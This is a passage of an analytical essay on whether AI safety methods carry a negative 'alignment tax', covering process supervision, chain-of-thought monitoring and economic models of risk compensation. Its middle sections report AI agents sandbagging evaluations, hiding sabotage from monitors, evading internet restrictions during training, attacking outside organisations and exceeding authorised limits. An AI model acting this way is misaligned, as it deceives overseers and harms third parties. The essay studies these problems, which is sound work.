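The reader who objected that a developer could keep the useful part of a technique and drop the restraint gave the example of an AI agent that pauses before each action to think through the consequences. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has called this approach System 2 alignment, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. The agent could check whether an action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all of these. Building all the checks takes little more work than building one, but running the ethical check takes slightly longer, so it has a small alignment tax.

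The reader thought RLHF was similar, since training for helpfulness alone probably wouldn't reduce capability. In reply, AE Studio distinguished techniques that can serve either aim, depending on implementation, from techniques in which the capability gain is an essential part of how the alignment works. It put RLHF in the second group because every major developer uses it, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment.

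This distinction does not quite support the argument. Critics fear methods that can't align a model without making it more capable. Competition can spread alignment, as AE Studio hopes, only if developers can't get the capability without the alignment.

One way to test the stricter condition is to remove whatever part of the method makes the model safer and see whether the capability gain disappears. RLHF fails this test for refusals, because a developer can leave out the harmlessness data and keep the helpfulness. It passes for following instructions, but only because following instructions is itself the capability that customers pay for. Better instruction-following may help with models that misunderstand their users, but it doesn't protect against users who intend harm.

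Another reader argued that if a company knows a cheaper way to increase capabilities, whatever it spends on the alignment method is still a tax. Suppose spending $10 million on an alignment method raises a model's score by 5 points, and spending the same money on ordinary capabilities work would raise it by 8. The alignment method has a negative tax compared with doing nothing, but the model scores 3 points lower than it would have if the company had spent the money on capabilities. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might turn out to be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities.

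Another objection was that requiring a very capable agent to respect goal B can only reduce its success at goal A, because an agent pursuing A alone has all the same options. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, answered that developers should build other people's interests into the agent's own goals, so that alignment does not conflict with those goals. He suspects that important social skills may depend on this.

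The objection is correct for agents with equal abilities. Rosenblatt's reply succeeds only if caring about others makes an agent more capable, for instance because people cooperate with it more readily. An agent that only appeared to care might win the same cooperation, and a developer could then again get the capability without the alignment.

### Candidates for an inseparable method

AE Studio is most excited about prosocial algorithms, its term for designs modelled on human empathy and on people's ability to work out what others think. No system yet shows whether these designs would pass the test. An AI that predicts people's reactions well could use that skill to help or manipulate them, so passing would require the skill to come from concern for others.

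A reader proposed large datasets of machine-written text showing good human values or powerful AI systems obeying people. Developers already want synthetic data to increase capabilities, so they would need little persuading. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an early test of a similar idea, in which a model received extra training on documents about how AI systems behave. Documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in closely similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about aligned and misaligned AI led to much the same scores. These results cover only one approach, but they suggest that the alignment benefit may not last, regardless of any effect on capability.

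AE Studio's follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It lists ten techniques as evidence that safety measures can improve performance. One technique, multi-objective RLHF, produces a set of models that balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour differently. The models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can improve on one aim without getting worse on another. A developer who cares only about helpfulness can therefore pick the most helpful one. The list also includes a method for mitigating the alignment tax of RLHF, which is needed only if that tax is positive.

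A third technique has a model check its own reasoning. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that this makes answers more correct and reliable without extra training. That is a real gain if it holds up, but looking for mistakes in reasoning does not check what the model is trying to achieve. The method passes the test only if correctness counts as alignment, in which case much ordinary capabilities research would pass too.

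### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Process supervision has a better claim to count as a safety gain than any of these. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Under outcome supervision, developers reward the model for a correct final answer, while under process supervision they reward each correct step. The argument for its safety is that outcome rewards can reinforce bad methods that produce good results, which is a serious problem if an AI system might cheat or manipulate people to reach its target, whereas step-by-step rewards reinforce reasoning that people have examined and approved.

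*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics. A model trained on final answers alone got 16.6% of answers wrong, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people. Both used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts. The models differed much more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the outcome-trained model's had at least one wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the other model's.

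In 1,000 problems, the outcome-trained model would therefore reach about 834 right answers, 103 of them by faulty reasoning. The other would reach 852, 37 of them by faulty reasoning. Someone who checked only the answers would see little difference between the models, although the outcome-trained model used faulty reasoning for nearly three times as many of its right answers. The estimates of faulty reasoning are noisy because they come from human ratings of 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed.

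Much of this benefit came without anyone labelling steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the scores of reward models trained only on final answers surprisingly matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the answer labels. Training against such a reward model cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. They caution that the effect may be specific to their set of problems.

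The claim of a negative tax came from OpenAI the following year. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder mathematics problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions. They focused the labelling on solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake the reward model had missed.

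The process-trained reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities together. A ten-step solution with a 95% chance at every step would therefore score about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Lightman and colleagues then had a fixed version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked its favourite. Lightman and colleagues reported these results:

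| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-trained reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The process-trained reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing right answers to 72.9% of them, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large reward model labelled in place of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They think DeepMind got a different result because it used much less step-by-step feedback.

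OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concluded that the method has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and that this could lead more developers to adopt it. It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

The comparison supports the claim about performance, with an advantage of 5.8 percentage points, but the claim about safety is weaker. Lightman and colleagues deliberately trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether process supervision makes a model reason in ways people approve of. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* similarly complained that the experiments improved capabilities and connected the method to safety only by analogy.

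The reward model also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The model-written solution counted five ways for the bags to end up matching when there are ten, so it gave a probability of 1/6, half the correct figure. The reward model accepted the mistake. A language model trained with this reward model could learn to make more errors like this, since plausible errors would earn the same reward as correct reasoning.

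### What happened when labels became cheaper

Process supervision also had a positive development tax. In OpenAI's experiment, a program could check the final answers at almost no cost, but only people could label the steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labelling as costly, slow and hard to scale, particularly where it needs expert knowledge.

Researchers responded by automating the labels. In a common approach, a program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and scores the latest step by how often the finished solutions reach the right answer. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.875. This is much cheaper, but a badly justified step now scores well if the answer usually comes out right. Developers can still use the score to find roughly where a solution went wrong, which helps capability, but they lose the human approval that made process supervision attractive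 for safety. They can therefore get most of the capability benefit without the safety benefit, so the method is separable by the test above.

AE Studio called OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the strongest evidence to date that process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step, improves both capabilities and alignment. It cited a fourfold improvement on a difficult jailbreak-resistance test. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied that o1 was trained this way. The jailbreak result therefore shows that a more capable model can also resist misuse better, but not that process supervision was the reason.

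Later research on reasoning has relied more on rewarding outcomes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, write that most existing reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only final results, and that the scores from step-level reward models are often noisy. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to use step scores directly in this kind of training tended to fail. Both papers describe published methods, and companies may use different ones privately.

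Despite the 2023 benchmark result, process supervision may not have become standard because its scores are noisy, its labels are expensive, and a learned judge is easier to fool than a program that checks answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step-level reward models bring back the gameability and opacity that checkable answers had removed. It proposes having software check each step against a formal description of what that step should produce. Such checks can cover the form of a step exhaustively, but few of the judgements that matter for safety have a formal description.

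### Astra's chain of thought

Chains of thought have also helped safety in a simpler way, by letting people and other AI systems read a model's working for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has credited such monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. For a time this looked like the best example of a safety benefit inseparable from capability, because writing out steps helped models solve hard problems and the steps happened to be readable. But a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called this safeguard "fragile".

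OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model, released on 3 September 2026, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted jailbreaks better, stayed within its authorised limits more often, and handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

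Yet its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of the model hiding coded reasoning in ordinary text.

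A model that misbehaves less can still leave more misbehaviour unnoticed if it is harder to monitor. Suppose an older model misbehaves seriously 10 times in 100,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of cases, so one goes unnoticed. A newer model misbehaves 5 times, but monitors catch only 70%, so 1.5 go unnoticed on average. The newer model leaves fewer cases unnoticed only if monitors catch more than 80%. If the monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of the fall in flags may also come from misbehaviour they missed. OpenAI has responded by monitoring all of Astra's external use that involves tools, which adds an ongoing and "significant compute cost" for safety even though the model behaves better.

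Competition could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers concerns about looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times before producing text, so that more of the computation can happen without appearing in words. The experts it cites feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that rivals would take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

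AE Studio's adoption mechanism can also work against safety. A design that delivers more capability for the same compute spreads because competitors must keep up, whether it makes models safer or harder to oversee. Such a design can also undo an earlier negative tax. Readable reasoning, for example, has a commercial advantage only while models need to write down their steps to perform well. AE Studio allows for this in a footnote saying that negative taxes may become more or less feasible over time.

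Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning. Such a standard would need rivals to coordinate, which a negative alignment tax is supposed to make unnecessary.

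## How developers' own choices can cancel the gain

When a safeguard is improved so that it reduces a product's usefulness less, the developer decides what to do with the gain. Suppose a developer will give up 5% of a product's usefulness for safety, and one safeguard uses up all of that while halving the risk of a serious accident from 8% to 4%. Researchers then improve the safeguard so that it reduces usefulness by only 1%. The developer could use the remaining 4 points to add four more safeguards that each halve the risk again, which would bring it down to 0.25%. It could keep the extra usefulness and leave the risk at 4%. It could also release a more capable system that is twice as dangerous, which would put the risk back at 8%.

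Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who limit how much they will sacrifice for safety and, within that limit, choose the measures that add the most safety for what they give up. These developers use the saving to add more safety, so better techniques always make them safer. Redwood warns that developers do not always behave this way. A company trying to satisfy regulators or the public, for example, may choose whatever satisfies them.

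Developers can also cancel the gain by taking more risk (risk compensation) or by doing less safety work because others have done it (crowding out). Either can happen even if the safety method doesn't make models more capable. RLHF, for instance, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful models than they otherwise would have, separately from any effect it had on the models' abilities.

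### A model of one developer

In May 2024 the economist Philip Trammell explained risk compensation with a model of a single AI developer. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses a level of capability, *C*, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely it deploys it. *C* = 0 stands for the most capable AI that carries no risk of an existential catastrophe, so a world at zero can still have plenty of useful AI in it. Above zero, the chance of survival is

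*e*^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work slows the fall. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on a world that stays at zero. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer stops where the two are equal, which is where *C* + *k* = *S*. It therefore chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting that choice back into the formula for survival gives

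*e*^(*k*/*S* − 1).

If *k* is positive, this number falls as *S* rises, so extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table uses *k* = 1 and also covers the important case where the developer has no use for capability above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen, no upper limit | Chance of survival, no upper limit | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival, limit of 3 |
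|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

More safety work can lead a developer to build a dangerous system that it would otherwise have considered too risky. When the amount of safety work, *S*, doubles, the developer can have twice the capability at the same risk. Trammell compares safety work of this kind to a better way of growing carrots. A government that wants people to eat more potatoes should not promote the new growing method, because it makes carrots cheaper.

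How the developer responds to more safety work depends on *k*. At *k* = 0, the developer thinks a world without the new AI is as bad as a catastrophe, and it keeps the chance of survival at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If nothing limits capability, more safety work raises the chance of survival only when *k* is negative, meaning the developer prefers extinction to a world without the new AI. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is the most plausible case.

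The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. With *k* = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4, because the gain in capability outweighs the extra danger. Someone who values the world without the new AI at 5 instead of 1 would value the same three outcomes at 5, 3.64 and 3.78. So part of the dispute over risk compensation is about whose values count. One commenter on Trammell's model doubted that developers and safety researchers differ much in their values, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell agreed that this could be the bigger reason, but replied that the logic is much the same if the two sides' risk estimates differ by the same proportion at every level.

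### Why risk can rise and then fall

The limit on capability changes the result because a developer that already has all the capability it can use won't respond to extra safety by adding more. In the table, the developer reaches the limit of 3 when *S* = 4. After that, every unit of safety work raises the chance of survival, which returns to 0.61 when *S* = 6 and reaches 0.90 when *S* = 30. Risk is low at first because nobody builds the dangerous system. It peaks when the system is just safe enough for the developer to build it at full strength, and then declines.

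Aviation has followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and far fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Pilots had little reason to respond by flying more recklessly, since that would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

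The real-world evidence on risk compensation is mixed. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, also found a large effect, but many other studies have found little or none. Trammell's model offers an explanation. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver much more likely to win, so fear of a crash holds racing drivers far below the speed they would otherwise choose. Ordinary drivers have less to gain from speeding.

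Some alignment researchers object that the argument seems to imply that most safety work in other fields did harm. Trammell accepts that compensation is probably only partial in most cases. Developers take time to respond, so the risk is definitely lower for a period after each safety improvement. But that delay makes the response hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about the paper's long-run effect.

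### Which systems become safer

Trammell's formula assumes that safety work protects very capable systems as well as modest ones. Whether safety work makes people safer can depend on which systems it protects. Suppose a developer with *k* = 1 can release a modest system, with *C* = 1 and an 80% chance of survival, or a powerful one, with *C* = 3 and a 30% chance. The expected payoffs are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it releases the modest system. If researchers raise the powerful system's chance of survival to 50%, its payoff becomes 2.0. The developer switches, and the chance of survival falls from 80% to 50%. If they instead raise the modest system's chance to 95%, the developer still releases it and everyone is safer.

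Trammell therefore suggests that risk compensation is a reason for safety researchers to prefer work that protects systems that developers were going to release anyway. He adds that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems. One is that fewer people may be working on systems years from release, so new work on them is less likely to replace someone else's.

Mistaken beliefs can make compensation worse. Suppose the developer thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, it builds a system at level 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. A safety method that looks better than it is can therefore do more harm than one that developers correctly regard as weak. If the developer also overestimates how much extra safety work helps, each new method adds to the error. One commenter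 concluded that people should publicise the gap whenever a project's real benefit falls far short of its apparent one.

This argument applies differently to evaluations of dangerous behaviour than to methods that prevent it. If an evaluation shows that a system is riskier than its developer thought, the developer has a reason to choose less capability. The commenter who doubted that risk compensation matters much today argued that a lot of technical safety work has this effect, because it helps companies agree on how great the danger is. The company most confident in its own safety is then less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell agreed that his argument would not apply to such work.

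### Developers that compete

A developer with rivals has another reason to use safety gains to build more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model of this situation by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A breakthrough in alignment lets the company get the same performance at less risk, but also lets it pursue riskier systems to beat its competitors. Competition can erode the whole benefit, leaving AI systems as dangerous several years later as they were before the breakthrough.

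The exception is a company already at its performance boundary, where more performance would be too expensive. It cannot use the extra safety to compete, so the risk falls. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. If companies are holding back on performance, small safety improvements may encourage more reckless behaviour, and only large ones are sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that if an improvement also moves the performance boundary outwards, even companies at the boundary will offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk. A capabilities externality would move the boundary in this way.

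Trager's model and Trammell's differ on the worst case. Trammell thinks that safety work will typically do more harm than good if developers value the world without the new AI and are holding back a lot. Modeling Cooperation calls a rise in total risk possible but "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires two conditions: the safety improvement must work at all levels of performance, and the contest between developers must take a particular mathematical form. Trammell's formula assumes the first condition, so the disagreement depends largely on whether real safety methods keep working on much more capable systems. If a method stops working, developers have little safety gain to exploit, but the most dangerous systems are unprotected.

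Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked a related question: does safety improve when computing power becomes cheaper? In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is

*p* = *B* × *X*_p^*β*,

and its safety is

*s* = *A* × *X*_s^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*.

Here *X*_p and *X*_s are the compute it spends on performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance respond to more of it. The last term, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and Jensen and colleagues treat it as the size of the safety tax. The value of *θ* is low or negative when the market rewards only safe products. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often.

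A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner receives a prize, and everyone pays a cost if there is a disaster. The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are *s*, so *s* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. Jensen and colleagues searched by computer for spending levels at which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

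They found that when developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if

*θ* > *α* ÷ *β*.

This happens because, in the formula for safety, doubling a developer's compute for both safety and performance multiplies its safety odds by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). The table assumes that safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute (*α* = *β* = 0.5) and that the developer starts with an 80% chance of causing no disaster.

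| Size of the safety tax (*θ*) | Change in the safety odds when compute doubles | New chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | × 1 | 80% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 74% |

When safety becomes much harder as performance rises, a developer has to move a larger share of its compute into safety just to stay as safe as before, and competition discourages that. The condition for whether cheaper compute helps or harms does not include *A*, the productivity of safety work. A one-off improvement that makes every safety method twice as productive therefore does not change whether cheaper compute helps or harms, but research that stops safety from getting harder as performance rises can change this.

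Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy makes that developer safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small one may do harm by pushing a rival that has fallen behind to cut corners on safety. Subsidising a safety-conscious developer reliably improves safety only if its rivals think safety is far easier to achieve than that developer thinks it is, and only if the danger comes from the winner alone. If the developers disagree instead about how bad a disaster would be, subsidising the less cautious one is often better, because it has less need to cut corners once it is ahead, and the cautious developer will not cut as many to keep up.

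The model has no closed-form solution, so Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of numbers rather than proving them. Its developers choose once and cannot leave the race. The model also varies the price of compute rather than the price of a safety method, so it bears only indirectly on research that lowers the alignment tax. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's three authors, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because a developer that cut its safety work would lose the discount.

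Similarly, in an economic model covered by UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the AI race becomes riskier as more firms join it. Firms can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower development. If several firms can do this, they have less reason to use each safety improvement to move faster.

### Whether developers are holding back

The main objection to the risk-compensation argument is that it applies only to developers that are holding back for safety reasons. A company that already builds the most capable system it can will not build a more capable one because someone has made it safer. A commenter on Trammell's model did not think developers were showing meaningful restraint in 2024, and thought it plausible that they never would. Without such restraint, developers would not offset the gain from safety work by building more capable systems.

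Trammell accepted this as a description of 2024, when he thought safety concerns were doing little to limit the most advanced systems, but he expected it to change. If a company could build a system that offered enormous benefits at a large risk of catastrophe, fear would lead it to choose a much less capable system than it otherwise would, and safety work would then influence its choice much more.

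Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats capability restraint as a separate factor in developing advanced AI safely, alongside progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. Risk compensation occurs when progress in safety weakens restraint. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much restraint developers were exercising beforehand.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after security incidents involving their models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.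 Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it did so because an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company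 had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

These decisions mean that the objection no longer holds as simply as it did in 2024. OpenAI withheld a more capable model and made further training depend on better safeguards, so any research that helps it build those safeguards sooner will bring the next training run forward. Trammell's model predicts this response, although the run may still be safer than the one OpenAI stopped.

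The restraint was also limited. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. In the table with a limit of 3, a developer holding back only slightly might have *S* = 3.9 and choose a capability of 2.9. It has almost nothing left to gain by compensating, and after one more small improvement in safety, further safety work reduces the risk. A company that holds a model back for a year has more to gain by compensating, and it is too early to know how long OpenAI will hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

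Besides concern for humanity, the companies had commercial reasons to hold back, because an agent that exceeds its authority can break the law and drive away customers. The motive hardly matters for risk compensation, because a developer that delays a release for fear of lawsuits will also release sooner when that danger falls. The developer's rule for deciding what to release matters more. Suppose a company releases any system that it judges to have at least a 95% chance of causing no disaster. Better safety methods then let it release more capable systems, and the risk of each release stays at 5%. The extra capability cancels the safety gain but never outweighs it. A company that weighs risk against reward, like the developer in Trammell's model, may accept more risk as its methods improve. If it instead requires a lower risk for more powerful systems, it will keep part of the gain.

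### Safety work that companies would have paid for

Outside safety research can crowd out developers' own even if developers exercise no restraint. In 2026, a contributor to the EA Forum argued that AI companies have commercial reasons to fund safety research, and do so until another dollar spent on it earns as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. Outside work of the kind companies would fund anyway therefore replaces their own and makes almost no difference to the total.

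The companies' commercial motives are fairly clear. *Why AI safety should be for profit* lists lawsuits, regulatory fines, the need to keep talented staff and nervous investors as the pressures that move companies. A participant in the discussion under *ceselder's Shortform* went further and called alignment probably the biggest bottleneck on selling AI agents that use software tools. Customers do not want an agent that leaks their personal information or writes code that only pretends to pass its tests. Another participant only partly agreed.

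Suppose a company has $1,000 million to spend, and the return on another dollar is proportional to 100 ÷ (total safety work) for safety and 900 ÷ (capabilities spending) for capabilities. It equalises the two returns by spending $100 million on safety and $900 million on capabilities. Now a charity funds $30 million of safety work that the company can use in place of its own. The company cuts its safety spending to $73 million and raises its capabilities spending to $927 million, because 100 ÷ (73 + 30) equals 900 ÷ 927. Total safety work rises by only $3 million, and the other $27 million has in effect paid for capabilities.

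In the same example, the argument stops working in two cases. If the charity funded about $111 million of safety work, the company would cut its own to zero, and any charity funding beyond that would add to the total. If the charity instead funded research with no commercial value, such as a long-term attempt to align superhuman systems, the company would have no spending of that kind to cut, so the whole $30 million would add to the total.

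Lowering the alignment tax works differently, because it makes a company's own safety spending go further. Suppose a new method doubles what each safety dollar achieves. With the returns in the example, the company still spends $100 million on safety and gets twice as much for it, so nothing is crowded out. But if the company only needs a fixed amount of safety to satisfy its customers and lawyers, it will spend $50 million and move the other $50 million to capabilities. Which outcome is more realistic depends on whether companies want more safety as it gets cheaper. The fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, was a gain of this kind, since the company kept using them.

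Where a company puts freed resources also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to its customers. In the model, the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute. If outside work let this developer cut its safety share to 3% and move the difference to capability research, capability progress would be about 2% faster. If it gave the difference to its customers instead, they would get better service and no dangerous capability would arrive sooner.

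Gan focuses mainly on rules that would make developers spend more on safety, and mentions the AI Futures Project's proposal for a minimum share of compute for safety research. A minimum prevents crowding out if it is high enough to constrain the company. In the example with the charity, a company required to spend at least $100 million on safety could not have cut its spending, and total safety work would have risen by the full $30 million. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. He also notes that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could meet the minimum by relabelling capability projects as safety research.

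The argument about commercial incentives has several weaknesses, and the contributor who made it acknowledges some of them. One is that a company that funds safety to protect its reputation may settle for a model that scores well on visible tests, and may cover up a problem in a way that makes the model deceptive. A researcher who cares about the underlying danger may do the same job better, so the contributor does not regard safety work inside AI companies as useless.

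Some companies may spend more on safety than is commercially justified, and they may not cut that spending when outsiders contribute. The contributor adds that saving a company money is a benefit if it really cares about the good of humanity and pursues it sensibly. But publishing a useful safety method saves money for every company that uses it, including careless ones. The contributor does not think this matters much at present, because safety budgets are so small.

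The most important reply in defence of tax-reducing work concerns timing. Companies reach the commercially best level of safety spending only after a delay, so a method that arrives a year earlier gives users a year of extra protection, even if a company would eventually have developed it. Christiano claims this kind of benefit for earlier access to RLHF. The contributor also allows for timing, describing work that could come out of an AI company within a couple of months as much less useful. The argument hardly applies to work that companies would not do for five years.

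### Fewer warning signs

The contributor's second claim is that visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces the number of failures, so awareness fades and effort declines. This process keeps effort near the level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen. Safety work that prevents visible failures may therefore only replace effort that those failures would have prompted.

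How much it replaces depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that whenever total safety effort rises by one unit, the resulting fall in visible failures leads companies and governments to reduce their own effort by *g* units. If outsiders add one unit, the total rises in the end by

1 ÷ (1 + *g*).

Half of the outsiders' work survives if *g* = 1, and a fifth survives if *g* = 4. Developers cancel all of it only if their reaction is unlimited, so the contributor's description of such work as "mostly useless" holds only if that reaction is very strong.

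Events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence that safety effort rises after failures. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the contributor thinks the attack greatly strengthened companies' commercial reasons to invest in safety. There is less evidence that effort falls when failures become rare. A company that has hired a security team and built a monitoring system is unlikely to dismantle them after a quiet year, and the knowledge gained from safety research remains even if its budget is cut.

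The contributor draws a stronger conclusion for people who are very worried about AI. The thermostat works only while AI systems are too weak to take over, because after that, inadequate safety leads to a takeover instead of a warning. People who expect safety to be inadequate by then may hope that a large but contained failure happens first and persuades governments to agree on a treaty. On that view, safety work that makes such a failure less likely would do harm. The contributor calls the harm small, since early minor failures might also prompt work that prevents larger ones.

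This depends heavily on how likely disaster is without a treaty. Suppose a treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 10%. Suppose also that some safety work lowers the risk without a treaty by 5 percentage points, but prevents so many visible failures that the chance of a treaty falls from 20% to 10%. The total risk is then:

| Risk without a treaty or the safety work | Total risk without the safety work | Total risk with the safety work |
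|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 42% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 77.5% |

The safety work helps in the top row, makes almost no difference in the middle and does harm in the bottom row. Critics of this kind of argument have likewise said that if disaster is merely possible, removing some of the failures that could cause it lowers the risk, and that anyone who objects must believe disaster is close to certain. The assumption that one line of safety research could halve the chance of a treaty is also generous to the argument. The table leaves out the harm that failures can do to people even when someone contains them.

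The contributor also accepts that governments could do too little or too much in response to a warning, and therefore recommends funding people who can explain a failure to politicians and who have a policy ready. The argument does not apply to work that hardly affects visible failures. The contributor's examples are ambitious alignment research for much more capable systems and research on how to verify a treaty.

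### When alignment does not address the danger

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a related argument against treating alignment as the goal. He thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than that the AI itself might escape control. On this view, much well-meant alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. InstructGPT's training, for example, made it better at following both harmful and harmless instructions.

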